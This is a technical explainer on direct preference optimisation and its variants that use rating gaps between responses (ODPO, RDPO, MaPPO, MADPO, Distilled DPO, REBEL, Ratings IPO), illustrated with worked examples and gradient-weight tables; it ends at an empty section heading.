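# Preference optimisation losses that use rating gaps

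## Preference pairs, ratings and direct preference optimisation

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned from a very large body of text and, usually, from worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which response is better, and adjust the model towards the better kind. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is among the most widely used methods for this stage. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. DPO uses only the order of the two responses. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several changes to it that also use how much better the preferred response is.

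DPO and its variants are losses. A loss is a number that the training program computes for each example, and training changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. The properties of a loss that matter here are where it is lowest and how strongly each example changes the model during training.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, of which a judge has preferred one, y_w, and rejected the other, y_l. The judge may be a person or a language model. A rating is a number that a judge gives to a single response, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. If both responses have ratings, the rating gap g is the rating of the preferred response minus the rating of the rejected one.

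Most of what follows uses two example pairs. In the close pair, the responses are rated 8 and 7.5, so g = 0.5. In the wide pair, they are rated 9 and 6, so g = 3. A data set that records only which response was rated higher does not distinguish the two pairs.

### Why most data keep only the order

Recording only the order of responses is a practice that comes from work with human raters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores, which represent the same quality regardless of who gives them or when. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that rankings tend to be less noisy than ratings.

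This reason is weaker now that much of the judging is automatic. According to Lambert, most of the popular data sets for DPO-style training contain preferences that a strong language model produced by judging other models' outputs. The first of these was UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. In such data sets, the binary label is derived from the ratings and records only which response scored higher, so the rating gap is also available. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, which requires no ratings.

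### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from choices one needs some account of how choices arise. The usual one is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

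The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 62%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged.

One rating point does not necessarily equal one unit of reward. If it did, we could put the ratings of the example pairs straight into this formula and conclude that judges would agree on the close pair 62% of the time and on the wide pair 95% of the time. A loss that uses g therefore has to set a conversion between rating points and reward.

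The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong about the choices themselves. Under it, the log-odds of a preference with probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), equals the difference in reward. Differences add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Real judges might prefer A to C only 75% of the time. They would still rank A over B over C quite consistently, but no assignment of scores could reproduce their choices. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger model does not remove this error, because the error comes from representing preferences by score differences. Ratings do not remove it either, because a gap between two ratings is itself a score difference and obeys the same rule.

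Pukdee and colleagues show that, with enough data, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the true choice probabilities whenever some set of scores can represent them. Otherwise, it converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to those probabilities.

### The reward objective and its closed-form solution

Before DPO the standard procedure had two steps. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the preference pairs by the Bradley–Terry formula, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. Together these make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts. The second step looks for the π that maximises

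E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses that π itself writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Let u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) be the probability ratio of a response. The divergence is then the average of log u over responses from π, and it is zero only when the two models agree. It is one member of a larger family, the f-divergences, and other members can take its place. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses on which its makers trained it, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

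This problem has an exact solution, from which the DPO loss is derived. Lambert goes through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training. The main steps are as follows.

1. Both terms are averages over responses from π, so they combine into one: maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π / π_ref).
2. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of log(π / π_ref) − r(x, y)/β. That is the same as the average of log[π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))].
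3. The expression under π would make this a KL divergence if it were a probability distribution, but its values over all responses do not sum to 1. Their sum is Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), the normalising constant. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, which we can call π_r, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x).
4. Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the divergence is open to change. Its smallest value is zero, at π = π_r.

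The best model is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The better response ends up with a probability of 73% when β = 1, 52.5% when β = 10, and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

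The formula is of little direct use for a real language model because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, and nobody can compute that sum.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues got around the difficulty by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

So any reward function can be written in terms of the model that is optimal for it, at the cost of one awkward term. The Bradley–Terry formula, however, needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

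r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = [β log u_w + β log Z(x)] − [β log u_l + β log Z(x)] = β log u_w − β log u_l.

Here u_w and u_l are the probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The two β log Z(x) terms cancel because Z depends on the prompt, which is the same for both responses. This is the shift described in the Bradley–Terry section, where adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no preference.

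What remains involves only quantities that a computer can read off the two models. The term β log u is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the policy gap:

h = β log u_w − β log u_l.

("Policy" is the word that reinforcement learning uses for the model in training.) Under Bradley–Terry the probability of the observed choice is σ(h). The last step is to put the model in training where the unknown optimal model stood, and to choose its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. That means minimising the average over all pairs of

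**DPO loss = −log σ(h).**

There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and the training program does not have to sample new responses as it goes.

The gradient of this loss, the direction and size of the step that each pair contributes, takes two lines to find. The derivative of log σ(h) with respect to h is 1 − σ(h), which equals σ(−h). The derivative of h with respect to the parameters involves only the model in training, since the reference model is frozen. Together they give

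gradient = −β · σ(−h) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

The bracket is a direction that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The pair's weight, σ(−h), is the probability, under the model's current implicit rewards, that a judge would prefer the rejected response. A pair in the wrong order therefore gets a large weight, and a pair in the right order with a wide policy gap gets almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

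| Policy gap h | Implied probability of the recorded choice, σ(h) | DPO loss | Gradient weight σ(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The factor β shrinks these gaps. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that setting, h = 1 means the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, since training began. The change per token can still be small in a long response, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Over 200 tokens, a factor of e^10 is an average change of about 5% per token.

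### The two example pairs at the start of training

When training begins, the model and the reference model are the same, so every probability ratio is 1, every implicit reward is 0, and h = 0 for every pair. The close pair and the wide pair both have a loss of log 2 = 0.693 and a gradient weight of 0.5, because nothing in the DPO loss distinguishes a near tie from a clear win.

After the first steps, the two pairs' policy gaps will start to differ for reasons unrelated to their ratings. If the rejected response in the close pair has a formatting quirk that the model can easily learn to avoid, that pair's policy gap may well grow faster than the wide pair's.

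The two pairs also have the same optimum. The loss −log σ(h) keeps falling as h grows, so no finite h minimises it. Wills and colleagues show that, in general, when several judges label the same pair, the best value of h is the log-odds of the fraction of labels that favour y_w. If all the labels agree, that fraction is 1 and the best value is infinite. This is always true of a pair with a single label, whether its rating gap is 0.5 or 3.

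### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, saw a practical danger in this. Suppose judges truly prefer one response 80% of the time. The right policy gap is then log 4, about 1.39. But if the data set has only three labels for the pair, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three favour that response. In that case, the optimum for DPO is a model that never writes the other response, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty, which was meant to keep the model near its starting point, has no effect on the optimum. They argue that two-step RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model and its scores stay finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks that protection.

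They illustrated the point with a very small experiment. The "model" was three numbers giving the probabilities of three possible actions, and the data held one comparison for each pair of actions, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top-ranked action at every penalty strength they tried. Real training runs are shorter, and the same parameters have to fit many thousands of pairs, so the collapse may be much less complete. Early stopping also helps, as the paper acknowledges.

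Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its objective replaces the log-odds of a preference, which can be infinite, with the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The result is a squared loss. In terms of the policy gap, and leaving aside a constant factor, it is

**IPO loss = (h − ½)².**

The ½ arises because the loss uses each pair's single label twice, once for each order of the responses. The label and the target for h are both 1 when y_w is compared against y_l, and both 0 when the order is reversed. A squared loss with these two targets is lowest halfway between them, at ½. In the three-action experiment, IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong, as it should.

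IPO thus gives every pair the same finite target gap. Both example pairs start with a loss of 0.25 and the same gradient with respect to h, and both reach their lowest loss at h = 0.5. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this uniform target strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true gap is smaller than 0.5 and dampens it for pairs whose true gap is larger. If a rating point were worth one unit of reward, IPO's target would equal the close pair's gap but only a sixth of the wide pair's.

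### When choices alone can reveal strength

Preference labels do carry information about the strength of a preference if enough are collected for each pair. Suppose again that a rating point is worth one unit of reward, and that 100 people independently label each example pair. About 62 would choose the higher-rated response in the close pair, and about 95 in the wide pair. The log-odds of these frequencies are 0.49 and 2.94, very close to the original gaps of 0.5 and 3. DPO trained on all 200 labels would therefore have a different finite target for each pair, and would not need ratings.

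Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out, however, that real data sets typically hold only one comparison for any two responses to a prompt, which is too few to estimate a frequency. In the example, the single label would favour the higher-rated response with a probability of 62% for one pair and 95% for the other. If both labels did so, which is likely, the two records would be identical.

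The model does get some information about the strength of a preference from other pairs. A language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so if judges split evenly over one sort of difference and agree about another, the fitted policy gaps should tend to be smaller for the first. How well this works depends on the data. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons a Bradley–Terry fit needs depends on the size of the gaps and how well the comparisons connect the items. Chess ratings work because each player meets many opponents, whereas a response in a preference data set may well be compared with only one other.

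Whitfill and Slocum raise a further objection that collecting more labels would not resolve. One response might differ from its alternative only in lacking an obvious spelling mistake, while another gives correct medical advice where its alternative gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements the same size. The frequency with which a response is chosen measures how reliably judges agree, which is not always how much the difference matters to them. If raters can report how much it matters at all, they have to use some kind of number.

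### What a rating gap leaves open

Viano and colleagues start from an ambiguity in preference pairs. When one response beats another, both may be good, both may be bad, or one may be good and the other bad. The model should learn to imitate both responses if they are good and move away from both if they are bad. Every DPO step pushes towards raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the other's, which clearly fits only the mixed case. The loss also does not control what happens to each response separately. It depends on the two probability ratios only through h, which can grow while both responses become less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

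The rating gap g distinguishes a close pair, where both responses are about equally good, from a wide pair, where one is plainly better, but it does not show how good the responses are overall. A pair rated 9 and 8 and a pair rated 3 and 2 both have g = 1, although a developer would want the model to write either response in the first pair and neither in the second. Subtracting the ratings removes whatever they have in common, just as subtracting the rewards removed Z(x). A loss therefore needs the individual ratings, not just g, to treat the two pairs differently.

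## Losses that ask for a larger margin when the rating gap is larger

The simplest way to bring the rating gap g into DPO is to subtract a margin from the policy gap h before applying the logistic function:

**Margin loss = −log σ(h − m(g)).**

Here m is an increasing function of the rating gap, so a wider gap gives a larger margin. If m is zero for every pair, the loss is the same as DPO's. Otherwise its graph is the DPO graph moved to the right by m, so it has the same loss (0.693) and gradient weight (0.5) at h = m as DPO has at h = 0. The gradient weight at any h is σ(m − h). The direction of each step is the same as in DPO.

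The margin m is a soft threshold. The gradient weight falls below 0.5 once h exceeds m, but it never reaches zero. Viano and colleagues note that this kind of loss encourages a policy gap at least as large as the margin and does not penalise a larger one. A pair with a single label therefore still has no finite optimum, and the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw in DPO remains possible. The margin changes the weight of each pair at a given stage of training, which can still affect the final model because all pairs share the same parameters and training stops after a limited number of steps.

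### DPO with an offset

The developers of Llama 2 had already used a margin in training a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applied the idea to DPO and derived it from a model of noisy choice. Suppose a judge perceives the reward of each response with a random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the two errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference follows the logistic distribution. The probability that the preferred response seems better is then σ(h), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability that it seems better by more than m is σ(h − m). DPO maximises σ(h) over the recorded pairs, and DPO with an offset (ODPO) maximises σ(h − m).

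The offset is m = α · f(g), where f is an increasing function and α sets its strength. In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues used the natural logarithm for f and set α to 1, which gives an offset of −0.69 for the close pair and 1.10 for the wide pair. A negative offset puts the threshold below zero, so the model has already passed it when training begins. The gradient weight at the start of training is σ(log g), which simplifies to g / (1 + g). It is 0.33 for the close pair, 0.75 for the wide pair and only 0.01 for a near tie with g = 0.01. This version of ODPO therefore gives near ties almost no weight at first, whereas DPO initially weights all pairs equally.

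One of their experiments, in which the task was to write positive film reviews, shows how often this can happen. A sentiment classifier rated the reviews from 0 (certainly negative) to 2 (certainly positive). Under their scoring rule, two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so the offset is always −0.69 or lower. Two reviews with opposite sentiments differ by between 1 and 2, which gives an offset between 0 and 0.69. They also tried the raw gap as the offset, but preferred its logarithm because it reached similar rewards while moving the model less far from the reference model.

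The derivation has a weakness. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that losses of this type, including their own, do not give the probability of the label that a rater actually recorded. If h = 1 and m = 1, there is a 50% chance that the preferred response seems better by more than 1 and a 12% chance that the rejected one does. In the remaining 38% of cases, the rater perceives a difference smaller than 1, and the loss does not model what the rater would then report. A full model would need a probability for every answer on the rating form, including "slightly better" and a tie. ODPO is perhaps best seen as a reasonable way to widen some gaps more than others, and its offsets as settings to tune.

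### Ratings DPO

Viano and colleagues arrive at nearly the same loss from a different starting point. Their Ratings DPO (RDPO) adds the rating to the reward that the model should maximise. Writing s(x, y) for the rating of a response, the objective becomes

E[r(x, y) + (β/β₁) · s(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The ratings count more when the new coefficient β₁ is smaller. As β₁ goes to infinity, the objective approaches the one from which DPO is derived. The rest of the derivation follows DPO's.

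1. The best model is π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β + s(x, y)/β₁) / Z(x).
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log u + β log Z(x) − (β/β₁) · s(x, y).
3. In the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the terms with Z(x) cancel, which leaves r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = h − (β/β₁)g.
4. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, and taking the negative logarithm, gives the loss.

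**RDPO loss = −log σ(h − (β/β₁)g).**

The RDPO loss is ODPO with f(g) = g and α = β/β₁, but its terms mean different things. In RDPO, σ(h − m) is the modelled probability of the recorded label, so the objection about unreported differences does not apply. The labels are evidence about r alone, while the trained model represents r and the ratings together.

RDPO may, however, count the same difference in quality twice. Suppose that a rating point is worth one unit of reward, that β/β₁ = 1, and that many judges label each example pair. The labels alone would lead DPO to policy gaps of 0.5 and 3. RDPO adds the rating gap to each, giving 1 and 6. Halving β in the original objective would have the same effect. More generally, when the ratings are perfectly accurate, RDPO in effect replaces β with the smaller coefficient ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is also the coefficient in the guarantee that Viano and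 colleagues prove for RDPO. A comparison of RDPO with DPO at the same β may therefore partly measure the benefit of a weaker penalty.

RDPO also needs a rating gap for every pair. When some ratings are missing, Viano and colleagues propose fitting a model to the available ratings and using it to estimate the rest.

### The example pairs under RDPO

With the usual β = 0.1, β/β₁ is 1 when β₁ = 1/10 and 4 when β₁ = 1/40. Viano and colleagues used β₁ = 1/10 in their main experiments and β₁ = 1/40 as a case of high trust. The table lists the gradient weights of the two example pairs as the policy gap grows.

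| Policy gap h | DPO, either pair | β/β₁ = 1, close pair (m = 0.5) | β/β₁ = 1, wide pair (m = 3) | β/β₁ = 4, close pair (m = 2) | β/β₁ = 4, wide pair (m = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.953 | 0.881 | >0.999 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.500 | 0.269 | >0.999 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| 12 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.500 |

When training begins, h is 0 for both pairs. At β/β₁ = 1, the wide pair starts with about one and a half times the weight of the close pair. At β/β₁ = 4, which puts more trust in the ratings, the starting weights are closer together, at 0.88 for the close pair and almost 1 for the wide pair. The pairs then differ mainly in the value of h at which their weights fall. The close pair has lost most of its weight by about h = 4, while the wide pair keeps nearly all of its weight until h approaches 12.

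Very high trust in the ratings can make them almost irrelevant early in training, because while h is far below m, the loss is close to m − h, a straight line with the same slope for every pair. Viano and colleagues got their best results with β₁ = 0.005 for SmolLM2-1.7B, which is much smaller than the 7 and 8 billion parameter models in their main experiments. If β is still 0.1, the margins for the example pairs are 10 and 60, and both pairs start with a weight of almost 1.

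At the threshold h = m, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^(g/β₁) since training began, whatever the value of β. For the wide pair, this factor is e^30 at β₁ = 1/10 and e^120 at β₁ = 1/40. Spread over 200 tokens, these are average increases of about 16% and 82% per token. A short training run may never reach the larger threshold, in which case the wide pair would push on the model with nearly constant strength throughout.

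A developer who wants an upper limit on h has to add one. Viano and colleagues tried a penalty that grows linearly once the difference between the policy gap and the margin leaves a fixed band around zero. The penalty slightly improved results for two of their three larger base models and slightly worsened them for the third, and they regard it as optional.

### When the label and the ratings disagree

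If a developer derives the labels from the ratings, g is never negative. But if the labels come from people and the ratings from a language model, the preferred response can have the lower rating, which makes both g and the margin in RDPO negative.

If people chose the lower-rated response in both example pairs, g is −0.5 and −3. The starting weights are 0.38 and 0.05 at β/β₁ = 1, and 0.12 and 0.000006 at β/β₁ = 4, where the pair with the wider gap has almost no effect on training. The remaining weight still favours the response that people chose, so RDPO never trains the model towards the higher-rated response of such a pair, however strong the trust in the ratings. With a small weight, the pair just does little to stop other pairs from moving the model in that direction.

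Errors in the ratings keep RDPO from learning from some correctly labelled examples, and the effect is stronger when RDPO gives the ratings more weight. Viano and colleagues tested this by swapping the two ratings in up to 30% of the training pairs while keeping the labels. Performance fell quickly at β₁ = 1/40 but hardly at all at β₁ = 1/10, which gives the ratings less weight. The logarithmic version of ODPO cannot use these swapped pairs, since a negative gap has no logarithm.

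### Rescaling the rejected response

Other methods use the rating gap to multiply part of the loss, where ODPO and RDPO subtract it. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, first scale the ratings so that the gap lies between 0 and 1. Calling this scaled gap d, their loss is

**MaPPO loss = −log σ(β log u_w − d · β log u_l).**

At d = 1 this is DPO. At d = 0 the rejected response has no influence, and training only raises the probability of the preferred one, with a weight that shrinks as that probability rises. The name stands for maximum a posteriori preference optimisation. Lan and colleagues multiply the Bradley–Terry probability by a prior built from the gap, and the product is the expression inside the logarithm. They acknowledge that other priors are possible, so the same derivation could give other losses.

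Unlike the DPO loss, the MaPPO loss also depends on where the zero point of the reward is set for each prompt. In DPO, the term β log Z(x) cancels because the two rewards have equal coefficients. In MaPPO, the coefficients are 1 and d, which leaves a remainder of (1 − d) · β log Z(x). MaPPO drops this remainder, which amounts to fixing the zero point separately for each prompt.

If the ratings run from 1 to 10, we divide each gap by 9, which gives d = 0.06 for the close example pair and 0.33 for the wide one. At the start of training, both preferred responses receive the same upward push as in DPO, with a weight of 0.5. The downward push on the rejected response has a weight of 0.03 in the close pair and 0.17 in the wide pair. RDPO at β/β₁ = 1 would use the same weight in both directions, 0.62 for the close pair and 0.95 for the wide pair.

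Lan and colleagues motivate MaPPO with a near tie between two good responses. Both correctly answer a question about a printer's speed, and a reward model scored them at 0.95 and 0.91. DPO would push down the second answer's probability although nothing is wrong with it, and MaPPO multiplies that push by 0.04. The smaller push does not help when both responses are poor. Since d depends only on the gap, MaPPO pushes the model to imitate a preferred response rated 3 as strongly as one rated 9 when the gap is the same.

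### Giving close pairs more weight

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (MADPO) makes the opposite choice about which pairs deserve emphasis. The method first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and takes the difference between its two scores as g. It then multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a fixed weight:

w(g) = σ(c · g) / σ(g), where c depends on the size of g.

The coefficient c is above 1 for rating gaps below a chosen threshold τ, equals 1 at τ, and is below 1 for larger gaps. If c falls gradually from a limit of 2 towards 0, with τ = 1.5, it is 1.46 for the close pair and 0.36 for the wide pair. The weights are then 1.08 and 0.79, and the gradient weights at the start of training are 0.54 and 0.39. The close pair therefore has the larger weight, whereas the wide pair did under RDPO and ODPO.

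The reasoning comes from work on an earlier method, β-DPO. In that work, pairs with a large gap did best with a high β, which keeps the model from overfitting to them, while pairs with a small gap needed a low β for the model to learn the distinction at all. The disagreement with RDPO is about what a small gap means. A small gap could mark a subtle difference that the model has yet to learn, or two responses that are about equally good, in which case the label is nearly random. Extra weight is useful in the first case but harmful in the second, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

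*Margin Adaptive DPO* describes the effect as changing the best policy gap from g, which DPO would reach with accurate label frequencies, to c · g. For the close pair this means 0.73 instead of 0.5. The description is misleading for wide pairs because the weights have an exception. When the reward model rates the preferred response lower than the other by τ or more, the method sets w to 1, since the formula could otherwise produce enormous weights. With that exception, the best policy gap for a pair above the threshold is g + log w, which is 2.76 for the wide pair, not the 1.09 that c · g would give. The reduction from g is at most log 2, about 0.69. A label that strongly conflicts with the reward model's ratings (g = −3) also gets more weight than one that strongly agrees with them (g = 3), 1 against 0.79.

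These targets apply only when the labels for a pair reflect how often judges would choose each response. With one label per pair, w changes only the size of the step. The loss has no threshold for w to shift, and as the margin grows, the gradient shrinks at the same rate as in DPO.

### Margins when some prompts are noisier than others

The methods so far assume that every prompt produces equally reliable choices. But raters are probably less consistent when a prompt is vague, and the same difference in reward then gives a probability closer to 50%. Khorasani and colleagues model this by dividing the reward difference by a scale q(x), which is large for noisy prompts. They combine the scale with a margin in two ways:

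**Advantage-only loss = −log σ(h/q − m)**

**Whole-residual loss = −log σ((h − m)/q)**

In the advantage-only form, the threshold is h = q · m. With m = 3, the threshold is 6 for a prompt with q = 2 and 1.5 for a prompt with q = 0.5, so the policy gap must be wider on a noisy prompt before the gradient fades. In the whole-residual form, the threshold is 3 for every prompt, and q controls how sharply the gradient changes around it. Doubling q from 1 to 2 lowers the gradient with respect to h from 0.95 to 0.41 at h = 0 and raises it from 0.05 to 0.09 at h = 6.

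The choice of form depends on what raters mean by "much better". If they mean a large difference in quality, the margin is in units of reward and the whole-residual form follows. If they mean a difference that is large compared with their own uncertainty, the margin is in units of noise and the advantage-only form follows. Khorasani and colleagues found that other raters agree more with stronger judgements, but they note that this is expected under either interpretation.

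A small network predicts the scale q, within the range from 0.5 to 2, from features of the prompt. To fit it, the prompts are split into five groups, and five pilot models are each trained on four of the groups. Each pilot's policy gaps are then measured on the group it has not seen. Fitting pushes q up where the pilot's policy gap is smaller than the margin and down where it is larger, so the fitted scale may reflect a pilot's mistakes as well as any disagreement among raters. Another version of the whole-residual loss divides log u for each response by the number of tokens in that response. Without this division, a prompt can receive a larger scale just because its responses vary more in length. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) treat β as a random quantity and learn its distribution from the choices alone, without ratings or margins.

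Khorasani and colleagues also ask when the margins could pin down the scale of a single prompt. Suppose that we know the value of (h − m)/q for each comparison under that prompt, but not h or q. Take three responses A, B and C, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. The policy gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. If we add the known values for A–B and B–C and subtract the one for A–C, the policy gaps cancel and what remains is

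−(m_AB + m_BC − m_AC) / q.

If all three margins are 1, this equals −1/q, so we can solve for q. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, it equals zero for every q, so we can't determine q from it. Their theorem shows that, in general, the scale is identifiable unless we can assign a number to each response so that every margin is the difference between the numbers of the two responses being compared.

Ordinary rating gaps always fall under that exception. If m is proportional to g, the ratings supply the numbers, and collecting more rated responses will not identify the scale. Identifying it requires margins from another source, such as a separate judgement of strength for each pair, or from a function like the logarithm, in which case the scale depends on the function chosen.

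Khorasani and colleagues use separate judgements of strength from the data sets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, where people grade each preference from 1 to 3. The condition rarely holds even in these data sets, because most prompts have only one pair of responses and a single comparison between two different responses can never satisfy it. Excluding a stray record in each data set that compares a response with itself, none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 meets the condition, and 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 do. So for nearly every prompt, the fitted scale comes from what the network has learned from other prompts.

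## Losses that fit the model's preference to the size of the rating gap

A margin loss keeps falling as the policy gap h widens past the threshold. A gap-matching loss is lowest at a finite policy gap, which depends on the rating gap g, and rises beyond it. This holds for every pair, even one with a single label. If two responses are rated half a point apart, a model that strongly favours the better one has a higher loss than a model that slightly favours it.

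### The squared loss

The simplest gap-matching loss comes from the closed-form solution behind DPO. For the model that is optimal under a reward r, the policy gap between two responses equals the difference between their rewards, because the β log Z(x) terms cancel. DPO needs the Bradley–Terry model at this point, since it has only choices to learn from. If we treat the ratings as rewards, we already know what each policy gap should be, and can fit it by least squares:

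**Squared loss = (h − g)².**

The derivative with respect to h is 2(h − g), so at the start of training the gradient has size 2g, which is 1 for the close pair and 6 for the wide pair. The loss needs no preference label, because swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both h and g, which leaves the square unchanged.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) call this method Distilled DPO in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. The ratings come from a separate reward model, which scores all the responses once before training and can be larger than the language model. If the preferred response always scores 1 and the rejected one 0, the method is equivalent to IPO with a different β.

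A model that minimises the squared loss provably also maximises the original reward objective if rewards are finite, the reference model gives every possible response some probability, and the training pairs cover all of those responses. Real data sets cover very few possible responses. On a single pair, the loss still depends only on h, so likelihood displacement remains possible.

A finite target can still be far from the model's starting point. With β = 0.1, the target for the wide pair equals its RDPO threshold at β₁ = 1/10, which the model reaches only when the odds of the preferred response have grown by a factor of e^30. A developer who finds this excessive can multiply g by a scale η below 1. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* that lowering η in the squared loss is equivalent to raising β in proportion, so only one of the two needs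 tuning.

Fisch and colleagues tested Distilled DPO on summaries, treating one reward model's scores as the truth. This model scored the longer summary higher in 61% of the original pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share won by the longer summary from 20% to 80%, and trained a new reward model on each set to supply the ratings. The original reward model gave Distilled DPO higher scores than DPO and IPO when that share was at most 50% or above 60%. On a data set of helpful dialogue with no artificial bias, Distilled DPO and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons.

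The reward model in this experiment was trained on the same labels that DPO used, so its ratings added no new judgements. The gains probably came from the finite targets and from the reward model smoothing out noise across pairs. Fisch and colleagues also tried five reward models with different length biases. They trained the policy gap towards whichever model it already matched best and added a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This version did particularly well when the training data favoured short summaries.

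### The squared loss with fresh responses

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) uses the same squared loss in online training, where the model writes new responses as it learns. Each round has three steps.

1. The current model writes a response to each prompt. A second response comes from the same model or from a fixed data set.
2. A reward model scores both responses, which gives g.
3. Training minimises (h − g)², with h measured against the model as it stood at the start of the round.

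Because the reference moves each round, the policy gap keeps growing. A perfectly fitted round multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results, and the next round does the same. The policy gap relative to the original model is therefore g after one round, 2g after two and 6g after six. The close pair has a gap of 3 after six rounds, which the wide pair reached after one. The loss penalises overshooting within a round, but the gap has no fixed limit across rounds unless the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

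Gao and colleagues designed REBEL as a simpler replacement for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps four large models in memory during RLHF. In summarisation tests with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL outperformed both PPO and DPO. The comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of the loss, because REBEL also used newly generated responses and a reward model to score them.

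### Ratings IPO

The squared loss in Distilled DPO ignores the preference label. Viano and colleagues combine the two in Ratings IPO, which they obtain by putting the ratings into the reward, as in RDPO, and replacing the logistic loss with IPO's squared one:

**Ratings IPO loss = (h − (β/β₁)g − ½)².**

This is the Distilled DPO loss with its target raised by ½. If β/β₁ = 1, the target is 1 for the close pair and 3.5 for the wide one. The added ½ matters most for near ties. When g = 0, the target policy gap is 0 under Distilled DPO but ½ in favour of the labelled response under Ratings IPO.

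People's choices and a language model's ratings can also cancel out. If people chose the response that the language model rated half a point lower, g = −0.5 and the target is 0. If they chose one rated three points lower, the target is −2.5, and training moves the model towards the response that people rejected, which RDPO never does.

### Soft labels

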